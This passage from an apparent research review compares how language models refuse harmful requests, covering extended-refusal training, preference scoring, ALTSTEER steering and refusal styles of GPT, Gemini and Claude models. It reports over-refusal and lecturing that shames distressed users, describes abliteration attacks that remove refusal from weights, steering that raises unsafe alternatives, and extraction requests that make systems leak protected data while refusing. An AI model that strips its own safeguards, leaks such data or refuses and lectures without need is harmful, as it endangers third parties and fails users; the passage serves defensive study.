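Both models reasoned before they refused, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by running four models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 9% to 15% for GPT-5.3. It changed little for the other two models. Reasoning lets a model plan a fuller refusal, but whether it does so probably depends on its training.

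### Training on extended refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed only the fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o write replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply contained a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal statement and a short ethical rationale. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and two small Qwen2.5 chat models on these replies and 5,711 ordinary examples.

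Before this training, Llama-2 began its refusals of quite different requests, including ones about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and organised shoplifting, with "I cannot provide". In the paper's example of an extended refusal, the reply to a question about phishing first explains what email spoofing is, then refuses in the second paragraph. The training removes the stock opening but puts the parts of the refusal in a fixed order, so refusals could still be formulaic in structure.

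Training on longer refusals did not make the models less safe. All three retrained models refused every question in a separate set of 550 harmful ones, while the original models refused 93% to 100%. When the researchers then tried to remove refusal from the models' weights, the retrained models still refused 91% to 97% of the questions, while the original models refused only 14% to 21%.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute this resilience to the richer replies, which they believe spread refusal across more of the model's internal representations. Their comparison can't establish that, because the retrained models had seen 10,000 more examples than the original models, over 4,000 of them refusals. The difference could come from the length of those refusals, their content, the later position of the refusal statement, or the additional safety training.

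Two more models would help separate these explanations. One would be trained on the same requests paired with one-sentence refusals, to show how much the additional training contributes. The other would be trained on long refusals that are identical for every request, to test the effect of length without relevant content.

The fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and Kim suggest that content matters more than length, although the two studies measured different outcomes. When Kim and Kim repeated their tests on smaller and larger models, from 2 to 72 billion weights, training on rationales without a refusal statement again produced the fewest false refusals.

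Developers can also favour fuller refusals when they choose preference data. For direct preference optimisation, Zhang and colleagues had a model write several replies to each request. One scoring model rated helpfulness ($r$) and another rated harm ($c$, negative for safe replies). Among the safe replies, they preferred the one with the lowest product $r \times c$.

In an invented example, a terse refusal with $r = 0.5$ and $c = -4$ has a product of −2. An explained refusal with $r = 3$ and $c = -3$ has a product of −9, so it becomes the preferred reply even though the terse one is slightly safer. Like OpenAI's reward, this rule gives little credit to a reply that is safe but useless.

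The clearest evidence about length is Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which longer example replies produced longer refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report word counts, but they acknowledge that their method may produce longer explanations than users need.

### Changing the form without retraining

If a model can already write a fuller refusal, it may be possible to elicit one without further training. Kwon, Lim and colleagues did this in *ALTSTEER* (2026) by adjusting a model's activations during generation. They used a refusal direction and a second direction associated with explanations and alternatives.

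To find the second direction, they presented the same harmful requests with two different instructions. One asked for a single short sentence of refusal and nothing else. The other asked for a short refusal, a reason and one safe alternative. They averaged the model's activations under each instruction and subtracted:

$$a = \bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{simple}}$$

They then removed any part of $a$ along the refusal direction, so that the rest would mostly reflect what comes after the refusal.

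ALTSTEER emphasises refusal at the start of the reply and alternatives later on. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strengths of the two adjustments at token $i$ are

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}} = 1.5\left(1 - \sqrt{i/512}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alternative}} = 1 + \sqrt{i/512}$$

where 512 is the maximum length of the reply in tokens. The strengths start at 1.5 and 1. By token 128, they are 0.75 and 1.5. The adjustment applies only when the request already produces activations that align with the refusal direction, which leaves most ordinary requests alone.

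The researchers tested the method on four sets of harmful requests. In the table, the unsafe share is the percentage of replies with an alternative that contained unsafe content.

| Model | Replies with an alternative | Unsafe share of those replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 24.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 89.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% |

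Llama offered alternatives three times as often, but its refusal rate changed by only about 1 percentage point or less on each set of requests. The form of a refusal can therefore change a lot while the decision to refuse stays almost the same. Llama's weights did not change, so it could already write longer refusals than the brief ones it gives by default.

Qwen is also safety-trained, but it offered alternatives in most of its replies without any adjustment. This is further evidence that bare refusals come from particular training choices and not from safety training in general. The experiment doesn't show which choices made Llama brief.

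As the replies became fuller, the share of all Llama replies with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13% (the product of the two columns). When Kwon and colleagues used the alternative direction without the refusal direction, the unsafe share of replies with an alternative was even higher, at 25%. A firm refusal at the start seems to make the rest of the reply safer.

### How newer models refuse

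In their comparison of models, Li, Wang and colleagues show how OpenAI's refusals changed across releases. The percentages cover only replies that did not comply with a harmful request, and one reply can have several of the features.

| Feature of the refusal | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 92% | 23% | 9% |
| Apologises | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Offers other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |
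| Provides other help in the same reply | 7% | 66% | 39% |
| Describes the request as wrong or harmful | 4% | 55% | 61% |

GPT-5's greater use of alternatives is also expected from safe-completion. GPT-5.3 offered help more often than GPT-5 but provided it less often. Offering help usually takes fewer words than providing it, so refusals may have become shorter again. Features alone can't confirm the change in length, because a reply can give a reason and make an offer in 20 words.

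Methods other than OpenAI's can also produce fuller refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro provided other help in 67% of its refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 44%. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already described a preference for replies that were both helpful and within policy when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Li and colleagues describe the refusals of newer models as more varied than the fixed sentences of GPT-4o and the two Llama models. But new formulas can replace old ones, even in refusals that give reasons. GPT-5.3 offered other help in most of its refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its status as an AI in 68%.

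Changing a model's training also can't affect a refusal that the model didn't write. In about 2% of cases, the provider's safety filter blocked the request and the user received no reply from the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, this happened nearly 10% of the time.

### The case for keeping refusals short

A short refusal gives a model fewer chances to reveal something harmful. The increase in unsafe alternatives with ALTSTEER is one example of this risk, and refusals can also leak information directly. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested AI systems that had access to protected information and received requests designed to extract it. The information appeared in 52 of 895 final replies. In 27 of those, the system quoted the information while refusing the request. A stock sentence can't leak information this way because it contains nothing specific to the request.

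Short refusals are also clearer than partial replies. *RefusalBench* (2026) examined replies to biology requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Nine models refused fewer than half of these requests and partially assisted with at least 10%. The partial replies ranged from harmless related information to a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer. A user or automatic grader going only by the disclaimer could mistake the protocol for a refusal.

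A longer refusal can still be clear if it starts by declining. In Li and colleagues' test, 90% of refusals were explicit, but the Qwen3 models left the user to infer the refusal in 22% to 34% of cases.

Short refusals also leave less room for lecturing. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models, which mostly gave no reason, described the request as wrong or harmful in only 4% to 11% of their refusals. The other models did so in 55% to 91%. Even for requests about suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals across all the models included this judgement. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of someone already in distress.

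Part of this difference comes from how the study defines judgement. A refusal counts as judgemental if it calls the request illegal or harmful, which is hard to avoid when giving an ethical reason. Sympathy can also come across as judgement. Some replies to violent requests urged the user to seek mental health support, which Li and colleagues think could imply that the user is ill. Training examples can encourage lecturing too, as in the reply about the earbuds, which mentions "the obvious ethical issues" before explaining that theft is illegal.

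Explanations may also lose their value with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies over 18 interactions. Adding an explanation made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the request was harmful. Its explanations gave only two reasons, insufficient or conflicting information, so people may have tired of hearing the same ones.

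These arguments are weaker when a user has a legitimate purpose. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Suggesting an alternative can help a chemistry teacher whose question resembles a request for a weapon, but there is little reason to offer one to someone who has announced a plan to hurt people. OpenAI's policy similarly reserves the courteous disengagement for users who clearly intend harm.

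Developers can keep refusals brief without using stock wording. Kim and Kim's rationales, for example, were one sentence long and addressed the request. Naming what the user asked for carries some risk of repeating protected information, but much less than writing a page of alternatives does.
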